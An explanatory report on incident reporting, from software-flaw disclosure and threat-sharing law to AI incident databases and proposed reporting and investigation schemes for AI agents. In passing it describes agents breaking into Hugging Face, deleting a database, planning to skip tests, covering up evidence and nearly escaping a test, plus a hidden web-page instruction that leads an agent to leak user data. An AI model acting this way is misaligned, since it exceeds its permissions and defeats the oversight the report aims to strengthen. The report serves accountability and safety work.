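Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and sets a date for publication. The manufacturer gets time to prepare a repair but can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, with exceptions for unusual cases. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has used 90 days since 2014. Several proposed schemes for AI flaws are based on coordinated disclosure.

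Some evidence suggests that publicity makes companies repair flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Project Zero reported that manufacturers took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it had sent them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. This is weaker evidence, because companies were improving their security for other reasons too. Neither figure measures how many users installed the repairs.

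### Sharing centres and the 2015 Act

CVE numbers and disclosure rules deal with flaws, but a bank under attack also wants to know what other banks are seeing. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre, and the financial industry's opened in 1999. Members send in reports, and the centre can remove the sender's name before passing them on. Many centres label messages by colour to show how far they can be shared. Recipients can pass green information to others in their community, for example, but can't share red information with anyone else. The centres share reports much as INPO does, but they don't inspect or grade their members.

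Companies' lawyers still worried about lawsuits, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another or with the federal government (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). An indicator might be the internet address an attacker is using or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

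The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and from antitrust claims when competitors help one another. It exempts the information they send the government from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it against them. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is irrelevant to the threat. The Act doesn't require anyone to share. It also doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over the breach itself, so a firm that can safely report an attacker's address may still have good reason not to disclose the mistake that let the attacker in.

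The federal government's channel, Automated Indicator Sharing, distributes indicators in a standard machine-readable format. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2020 that few participants were contributing indicators and that the information often lacked the context needed to act on it. In 2024 the inspector general reported that between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. One reason was that a federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns.

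These figures show that legal protection alone was not enough to keep the federal channel heavily used. They don't measure all sharing, because the Act also covers private exchanges between companies, which may prefer an industry centre or a commercial service to the government.

On 6 December 2026 the Act was in force, but a temporary funding law passed that September had set it to expire on 11 December. Congress had already let it lapse twice, once during the government shutdown of 2025 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend its protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insisted that any long-term renewal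 include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

Industry groups and federal officials have warned that a lapse in CISA 2015 could discourage companies from sharing (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Researchers could test this by comparing how much companies shared before, during and after the two earlier lapses. Meanwhile, a presidential AI task force was discussing further ways to let infrastructure companies report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

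### Shared losses and shared names

INPO can demand more of its members because they are few and each has much to lose from another's accident. It has less power over companies that have not yet built anything. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a framework that INPO had developed for larger plants. Insurers may eventually push such companies to join, as they pushed the utilities, but an accident at a start-up before then could damage the whole industry.

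The software system absorbs newcomers easily. A student can report a flaw in a product from a company that has never heard of CVE, and the CVE number assigned to the flaw will work in everyone else's tools. But no visiting team checks whether the product's users have installed the fix, and a company can usually treat a breach at a competitor as no concern of its own.

That is less true when companies use the same code. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of products. Its users shared an interest in fixing the flaw, just as owners of similar reactors share an interest in fixing a faulty valve, but many didn't know which of their products contained Log4j. With a common name for the flaw, they knew what to look for, though each company still had to search its own systems.

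The US government also tried to set up something like aviation's accident investigations for software. Its Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and industry experts, published its first report, on Log4j, in July 2022. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked for companies with an interest in the outcome. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

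## 2018 to 2024: the first public databases of AI incidents

Aviation's archive of past accidents was also the model for the first well-known public record of AI failures. In late 2018 the researcher Sean McGregor began listing cases in a spreadsheet, because companies were repeating one another's mistakes and nobody kept a shared record of them. With help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, the spreadsheet grew into the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. McGregor's organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

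McGregor (2026) recalls in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that "incidents" was chosen as the name because "accidents" left out deliberate harm and "vulnerabilities" didn't describe events. "Incidents" could cover both a robot that injures a worker and a criminal who uses a cloned voice.

### How a news story becomes a record

Unlike NASA, which receives first-hand accounts from pilots, the AIID relies mostly on published accounts, and anyone can submit a link to one. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most submissions were news articles, and most contributors had come across them while reading.

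The editors treat each article as a "report" and attach it to an "incident", their own short summary of one event. In an early entry, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. One article reported that more than 50 workers needed treatment, and another reported that 24 went to hospital. Both articles belong to the same incident, as would a later lawsuit or official inquiry.

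The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. For the third question, editors consider whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't investigate the claims, so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

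By September 2026 the AI Incident Database's incident numbers had reached 1,697, according to its page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. Some of the newest entries describe old events. One is about a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader to track his estranged wife, and it appeared nearly four years after a local broadcaster reported his arrest in October 2022. A rise in new entries can therefore reflect editors working through a backlog.

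### An automated news monitor

The OECD opened its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023, using software instead of contributors and editors. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the remaining steps:

1. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
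2. The models label each article separately. If most of an event's articles have a different label from the event, the event takes theirs.
3. Another model writes a summary from three articles and records details such as the country and the type of harm.
4. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and is relabelling its older entries, which came from earlier software. Until it finishes, a change in the count around that date may result more from the change in software than from changes in AI.

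When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two collections in 2026, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. The monitor had over six times as many incidents, even though the OECD counts only actual harm as an incident and the AIID includes near harm. The monitor scans far more news, but it also splits single events into several incidents. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so a court case or a long feature months later may become a new incident. It also records some general articles about a type of harm as incidents, which is why 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm contained only three individual cases.

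The AIID has the opposite problem, because one entry can stand for thousands of events. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find its 2025 entries on the same subject. Of the 12 it found, six described individual cases, three described safety tests and three were general accounts. By the model's estimate, the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

### Matching new reports to old incidents

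Editors need to know whether a new article describes an incident they already have. Russo, Orlando and colleagues tried to automate the search for a match in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), using 815 AIID incidents and 3,805 reports from October 2024. Their program represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, then uses these lists to rank every known incident by its similarity to the new report.

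The program ranked the right incident among its top three for 98.2% of 475 test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search. Its score fell to 77.2% when it used only titles instead of the full text.

These figures probably overstate how well the program would work in practice. In a second experiment, Russo and colleagues added the training reports in the order they had arrived, as would happen in real use. The score was 95.3% with all the training data but only 88.3% at one intermediate stage. Every test report also belonged to an incident already in the database, so the experiment didn't show whether the program could recognise a new incident. An editor would still have to decide whether an incident was new, and a wrong decision would either hide an event or count it twice.

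### One interrupted scam in four collections

Two other public collections are widely used. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from the public. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that the repository differs considerably from the AIID in structure and level of detail. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents in the AIID, 1,600 of them according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*. It has no incidents of its own, so adding its total to the AIID's would count the same events twice.

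Suppose a criminal clones a man's voice and phones his mother to ask for money. She is about to transfer it when a bank employee becomes suspicious and stops her, and a newspaper reports the story.

| Collection | Would it include the scam? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Yes, as an incident | Near harm counts if something outside the AI system prevented the harm |
| AIAAIC | Probably | Potential harm counts, but the event must also be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
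| OECD monitor | As a hazard, not an incident | An incident requires actual harm |
| MIT tracker | Yes | It classifies what the AIID has accepted |

The OECD would also have counted this case as an incident if the mother had sent the money. Anyone using the OECD's total therefore has to decide whether to include hazards, which raise it by 58%, from 9,218 to 14,530. The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" is narrower still because it requires actual harm of a listed kind.

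Small details can also change how the AIID classifies an event. If a factory robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the AIID counts a near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the AIID usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. Aviation and nuclear engineers would probably want to know about both events, since a safeguard that had to act once may fail the next time.

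The AIID has a separate category, "issues", for harm that has not happened yet or that nobody has detected. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw would belong there.

### Sorting by cause and by harm

Some classification schemes sort incidents by what went wrong. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, available in the AIID, records the system's purpose (such as recognising faces), the technology it used and the technical failure that occurred. Each label is marked "known" or "potential". MIT's causal scheme records simpler facts, such as whether someone intended the harm and whether it happened before or after the system's release.

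Other schemes sort incidents by their result. One from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. MIT's domain scheme divides seven broad categories of risk into 24 narrower ones.

A newspaper can usually establish the harm more easily than the cause. In the warehouse case, reporters could count the injured workers, but they were unlikely to learn whether the robot had misjudged its grip or failed to recognise the can. Technical categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the methods used before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Reasonable people may also classify the same case differently.

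Sidhu and colleagues write that no scheme has been applied to the whole AIID in practice. This is true of classification by people, who have to read each case, but language models have since made full coverage possible. The MIT tracker has labelled every AIID incident under both MIT schemes. It is less clear whether the labels are reliable. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two experts on only ten incidents. A sample that small can reveal an obvious fault in the software, but not how often it mislabels a rare type of incident.

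### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harmful event and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and judge it within scope.

Small disadvantages at each stage multiply. In an invented example, a shocking answer from a well-known American chatbot has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, so its chance of reaching the database is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A lending program that quietly penalises people from certain postcodes, in a country with few reporters, has a 50% chance at each stage, so its chance is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The database would be about 34 times as likely to include the first event as the second.

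The MIT tracker's labels fit this pattern. Only 2% of AIID incidents happened before a system's release (MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*), partly because outsiders rarely hear about failures inside a company and partly because the AIID normally excludes errors that stay within testing. Socioeconomic and environmental harm, which tends to be spread thinly over many people, accounts for no more than three incidents in any year. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries are probably over-represented, and that incidents may have happened even where none are recorded.

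Journalists still quote the counts as a sign of growing danger. In TIME, Booth (2026) wrote that AI's potential for harm had become clearer and cited a 50% yearly rise in the AIID's reports from 2022 to 2024. Self-driving cars are a rare case where such figures can be checked, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these mandatory reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199.

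Abraham and colleagues also had a program label each month in each series with a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The labels matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, expresses the gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The comparison is slightly unfair to the AIID, because California's figures include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, and the AIID's seem to include some accidents in other states and in Teslas with a supervising driver. Even so, a reader would have learned almost nothing about safety on California's roads from the AIID's monthly counts.

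The articles themselves were more useful, because Abraham and colleagues could use them to identify when the company Cruise began to expand in California (June 2022) and the October 2023 incident that led to its withdrawal. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* is similarly modest in its approach. It sorts its entries into 14 themes and tracks how media attention shifts between them.

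### What a company's own records contain

Companies have far more detailed records of their failures. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's internal incident system to collect hundreds of thousands of incidents that occurred in its generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in these services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

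The gap arose partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. Those tools can detect when a service stops responding, but they may miss bad answers from a model that responds quickly. Users often had to report such cases. The AI services' monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0%, against 3.8%), and engineers took 72% longer on average to bring incidents under control.

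The 38.3% includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, so it doesn't measure how much the company learned from outsiders. Most of the severe incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments, which the AIID would normally leave out, but 14.5% involved faulty output from the model, and other developers could learn from those. Microsoft let the researchers publish percentages and selected examples, but not the number of incidents.

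### McGregor's conclusions after eight years

McGregor had expected companies and governments to build their own databases and share the contents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, June 2026), he concedes that this has not happened as he hoped. He thinks companies have held back mainly because of liability. An honest account of how a product hurt someone is the evidence a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find, and this legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits waiting.

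Governments have long collected reports of security flaws, and companies generally accept this. A public register of harm would be much harder to establish politically because it would expose powerful companies to lawsuits.

McGregor therefore recommends modest first steps. Companies should collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Governments should start with security incidents, clearly label them as security incidents, and extend the system to other failures later.

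The first step would improve each company's products but leave its competitors to make the same mistakes, which was the problem McGregor set out to solve in 2018. The second would initially miss failures that no attacker provoked, such as the database deletion at Replit.

Public databases can fill some of these gaps despite their bias. Sidhu and colleagues argue that they reveal incidents that a provider's own monitoring may miss. In August 2026, for example, Australia's public broadcaster reported that an AI program for transcribing medical appointments had added a false claim of illegal drug use to a patient's record. Mengesha and colleagues had found that, as of May, only the EU and two American states had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents, so no such law obliged anyone in Australia to disclose the error. The patient told a journalist, and by September the case was in the AIID.

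## 2024 to 2026: proposed designs for AI incident reporting

The public databases record a failure only after someone has published it. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers and policy groups proposed systems that would collect reports directly from the companies, workers and users who see failures first. These designs are mostly untried, so the arguments for them are based on experience in other industries.

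Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They break the design of a reporting system down into seven choices:

| Choice | Options | What they infer for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Each goal may need its own system |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders; a company, a regulator or another body | Several channels catch more; people trust a recipient that cannot punish them |
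| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Security details can help attackers, so they need different handling |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Near misses are worth collecting, without punishment |
| Duty | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandates suit severe harm, and voluntary channels can fill the gaps |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | It depends on how much reporters fear retaliation |
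| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | AI still lacks agreed methods of investigation |

The choice of goal affects most of the other design choices. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursued both goals, since fines discourage the candid reports needed for learning. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, similarly separates information sharing, incident reporting and incident response by function, and warns that a mechanism that mixes them may be too broad to act on.

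Wei and Heim looked only at American systems and did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. Their comparison can show which designs have worked in other fields, but not whether AI incident reporting would be worthwhile.

### Who reports, and who receives the reports

Extra reporting channels can bring in new cases and add detail to known ones. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most of the reports came through one system, but air traffic staff supplied another 7% and added information to a further 7% that others had already filed. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, while the American system for reporting harm from medicines uses one programme with several forms.

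In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. CSET defines citizen reporting as reports from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations. All three kinds of report would go to an independent outside body, such as a government agency or a professional association. A follow-up paper, CSET (2025), proposes standard components for mandatory reports so that agencies would collect comparable information.

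The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested a smaller start in 2024. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* recommended that the British government first report failures in its own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly stops someone's benefits. The government could begin at once because it would not have to persuade or compel any company. Meanwhile, officials would ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were and set up a pilot database. Existing regulators would each hear about some incidents, but Shaffer Shane thought they would probably miss new kinds of harm from the most capable models.

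Wei and Heim think outside researchers may need a separate reporting channel, because they find flaws that ordinary users would never notice. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed one, modelled on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules, and companies would promise not to take legal action against those who did. A shared service would pass each report to every developer whose systems might have the same flaw.

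Several of these proposals cite NASA's aviation reporting system as a model because NASA cannot punish the pilots who report to it. Wei and Heim also argue against having regulators collect reports, because an agency may not want to solicit reports that make its own oversight look bad. But companies may not join even an independent system. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

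Wei and Heim see further obstacles in AI. Developers compete intensely and share little technical information, and their employees have almost no unions to negotiate the terms of a scheme. A regulator that partners closely with the companies could also come to serve their interests.

If every regulator designs its own system, companies may have to describe one event many times. By 2023, the United States had at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, spread across 22 agencies. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework addresses this problem with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Countries can use the same criteria while keeping their own laws about who must report.

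### What triggers a report

Vague rules let companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers, under unclear rules about which defect documents to hand over, denied that there were defects or that the problems concerned safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

Precise rules can also contain loopholes. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

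*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, meaning one at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. The case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Unusually, the proposal defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

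Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a programmer with no security training find and exploit a flaw in realistic software. A programmer uses the model to break into a company's network, but an employee notices and disconnects the machine. Although nobody has suffered serious harm, the claim now looks doubtful, so the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the event.

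This definition covers near misses without listing them, and it adapts to each system. But it depends heavily on how the developer words its claims. A developer that makes only a few, vague claims will have few reportable incidents, so somebody would have to check each case before the system's release.

Ortega's regime applies to systems already released to the public, so it would not have covered the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Ortega notes, however, that developers could also write such cases for internal use.

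California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. In September 2026, GovAI, a research organisation, responded to the incident with seven recommendations for the American states and the EU. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also concluded from the case that information-sharing requirements needed to improve.

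| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | Recipient | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane | Public bodies, to begin with | Failures of AI in public services | A government body | A policy for government itself |
| Dixon and Frase | Organisations and the public | AI incidents | An independent outside body | Partly |
| Longpre and colleagues | Outside researchers | Flaws | Affected developers | No |
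| Ortega | Frontier developers | Events that weaken a national security case | A government agency | Yes, within 24 hours |
| GovAI | Frontier developers | Incidents and near misses, including internal ones | State and EU authorities | Yes |

### What a report on an agent must contain

A report that an agent deleted a database doesn't help another company prevent the same harm unless it also explains the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation investigators use for human error. It proposes looking for three kinds of cause: factors in the system's design and training, factors in the situation, and errors in how the agent handled its task.

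Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The failure of the software around the model to filter the page is a system factor, and the malicious page is a contextual factor. The agent also mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request. Ezell and colleagues call this a cognitive error, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. The developer could improve the filter or retrain the model, and a customer could block untrusted websites.

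To tell these causes apart, investigators need far more than a news story contains, and some of it is private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what belongs in a report from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks:

| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing private | Every input and output of the model and the surrounding software, with times and the model's written reasoning |
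| The system | Exact version, public documentation and basic settings | Training and evaluation records, and a log of changes |
| The tools | Each tool's name and version, and what the agent could do with it | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

An agent's written reasoning may show, for example, that the agent planned to skip the tests it was supposed to pass. But stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced the action, so investigators need to compare the reasoning with the rest of the log.

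Public accounts leave out much of this information. Kumar and colleagues designed their registry to record each agent's role, its degree of independence, how the trouble started and what happened to any safeguards. For 390 of the 487 records, or 80%, the sources did not say how the safeguards had performed. None of the 487 records had enough information to fill in the field for the agent's access to tools. The registry can therefore suggest situations to test, but it can't show which safeguards work. (The registry's compilers work for a company that sells security products for agents.)

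Companies also have to keep the logs long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. If a customer took six weeks to discover that an agent had altered its accounts, the logs might already be gone. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that the company can extend, and longer storage for agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts. GovAI wants regulators to specify what developers must preserve.

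*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post, advises companies to secure the logs and record the versions involved before they settle on an explanation. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for severe risks, warned that agents were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It recommended treating the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security, which would mean at least storing logs where the agent can't change them.

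An organisation that suffers an attack may not know whose agent carried it out. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.

### Who investigates, and with what access

METR published its proposals for investigations on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, inquiries into the worst ones.

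Such an inquiry would first examine which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause, such as training that had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned fix would remove it.

METR lists the access that researchers would need:

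- permission to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environment in which the incident happened
- interviews with staff
- a way to search the training data automatically, for example to count similar incidents during training

Ideally, investigators could also have a model trained without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A full inquiry might take months, so METR suggests that shorter inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

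Investigators of AI incidents can test an explanation by running the same model hundreds of times, whereas air crash investigators cannot repeat a crash. If AI investigators suspect that hidden text on a web page caused the failure, they can remove the text and see whether the failures stop. This works only if the company has kept that version of the model and enough of its original environment.

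The proposals differ on who should grant this access. Ezell and colleagues want developers to set up secure access programmes for serious cases, on their own premises or through special interfaces. Ortega would give a government agency legal authority to test the system extensively and examine some of its internal workings. GovAI would require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss.

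METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in on terms agreed with OpenAI. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at the company, agreed in advance to answer seven questions and took no payment. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on the published report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence that the NTSB has when it investigates air accidents, required by law if necessary.

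Anthropic voluntarily gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. But a company that grants access voluntarily can refuse it after the next incident, when it may have more to hide.

GovAI recommends that developers draw up plans to fix the failures an investigation finds, that someone check whether they have done so, and that the lessons be shared with the rest of the industry. Ortega would go further and let the agency order improvements at every relevant developer, including those that have not had the incident. INPO has similar influence over nuclear plants, but it can draw on decades of engineering experience. Without that experience, AI investigators might order every company to adopt a safeguard that later turns out not to work.

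### When a company gains by reporting

Here is a simple illustration of the incentives. A company's agent has damaged a customer's data, and nobody outside the company knows why. Reporting would cost R, which includes staff time, bad publicity, and lawsuits or fines that the report makes more likely. If the company stays silent, there is a chance p that someone will discover what happened. Its total cost would then be H, including any penalty for hiding the event. A company that cares only about money will report if:

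R < p × H

Suppose R is $10 million, of which $8 million is legal risk, p is 10% and H is $50 million. Silence has an expected cost of $5 million, so the company says nothing. The table shows what could change its decision, with money in millions of dollars:

| What changes | R | p | H | p × H | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10% | 50 | 5 | No |
| A safe harbour removes $6 million of the legal risk | 4 | 10% | 50 | 5 | Yes |
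| The penalty for hiding events rises by $70 million | 10 | 10% | 120 | 12 | Yes |
| Outsiders become better at detecting events | 10 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 | Yes |
| A weaker safe harbour and slightly better detection | 7 | 15% | 50 | 7.5 | Yes |

A safe harbour is a rule that protects those who report in good faith from some penalties or lawsuits. It should apply only to those who report. If a broader immunity also protected companies that hid events and lowered H to $30 million, silence would cost the company only $3 million, and it would stay silent even if R were $4 million. Aviation's waiver avoids this problem because pilots must prove that they filed a report.

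Penalties for hiding incidents do little when discovery is unlikely. If an agent nearly escapes from a test inside a company, the chance of discovery might be 1%. If reporting the incident would cost the company $10 million, being caught hiding it would have to cost more than $1 billion before reporting made financial sense. Lowering the cost of reporting would be easier. A short confidential form and no punishment might reduce that cost to $300,000. If being caught would cost $50 million, the expected cost of silence would be $500,000, so reporting would cost less.

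*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends safe harbours to lower R, legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting to raise H, and independent auditors to raise p.

Evidence from other fields gives the model some support. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports, though people don't always act as they say they will in surveys. They also cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. The drop in complaints is better evidence than a count of reports because it measures harm.

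The model doesn't cover companies that are unaware of the event. If the law punishes only those who knowingly hide incidents, a company can protect itself by not looking for them. Wei and Heim warn that firms may also keep fewer records if they fear a court will see them. These incentives are a reason to pair a reporting duty with logging requirements, and to punish negligence as well as concealment.

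### Immunity for companies

The waiver for pilots doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing, but AI companies usually fear lawsuits most. If a safe harbour protected a company from lawsuits as well as fines, people injured by its mistakes would have to bear their own losses.

Immunity could also make companies less careful. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $50 million lawsuit from 5% to 1%. It would save an expected $2 million, so the company would buy it. If an immunity law removed 80% of the liability, the safeguard would save only $400,000, and the company would have no financial reason to buy it.

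Some American politicians want to increase AI developers' liability. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley wants developers to face product-liability standards, which hold manufacturers responsible for defective products. That would give developers more reason to prevent incidents, but it would also raise R.

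Lawmakers could protect the report without shielding the company from liability for the event, much as the American law on sharing cyber threats does. A victim could still sue and demand the original logs, but could not use the report as evidence. The protection would be incomplete because lawyers could still use a public report to decide where to look. GovAI recommends only pilot schemes for safe harbours, which is sensible given how little evidence there is from companies.

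### Near misses and overload

Near misses are an attractive source of data because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event.

A regulator might struggle to handle the volume of near-miss reports. If an industry had 10 harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each, the regulator would receive 3,000 near-miss reports a year. Reviewing them at four hours each would take 12,000 hours, or the full-time work of about seven analysts. AI agents could produce many more near misses, since a permission check may stop them from taking a forbidden action thousands of times a day.

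Wei and Heim note that near-miss systems are usually voluntary, and that experts agree they should not punish people who report their own near misses. GovAI would make near-miss reporting mandatory for frontier developers but require independent investigations only of sufficiently serious ones. A regulator could reduce the work further by asking for individual reports only when an agent got past a safeguard, and for a count of blocked attempts. The count would still be useful because a sudden rise might mean that a new model behaves differently.

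### Frontier developers, or everyone who runs an agent

Ortega and GovAI concentrate on frontier developers, which are few and well funded and have the most capable models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this focus is too narrow. They were responding to a New York law that defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They think an agent's risk depends more on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

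Open models, which anyone can download and run, are especially hard to cover because their developers cannot see what people do with them on their own computers. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If the law required only the original developer to report, such an attack might never be reported. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, with stronger rules on conflicts of interest and systems that make reporting less burdensome.

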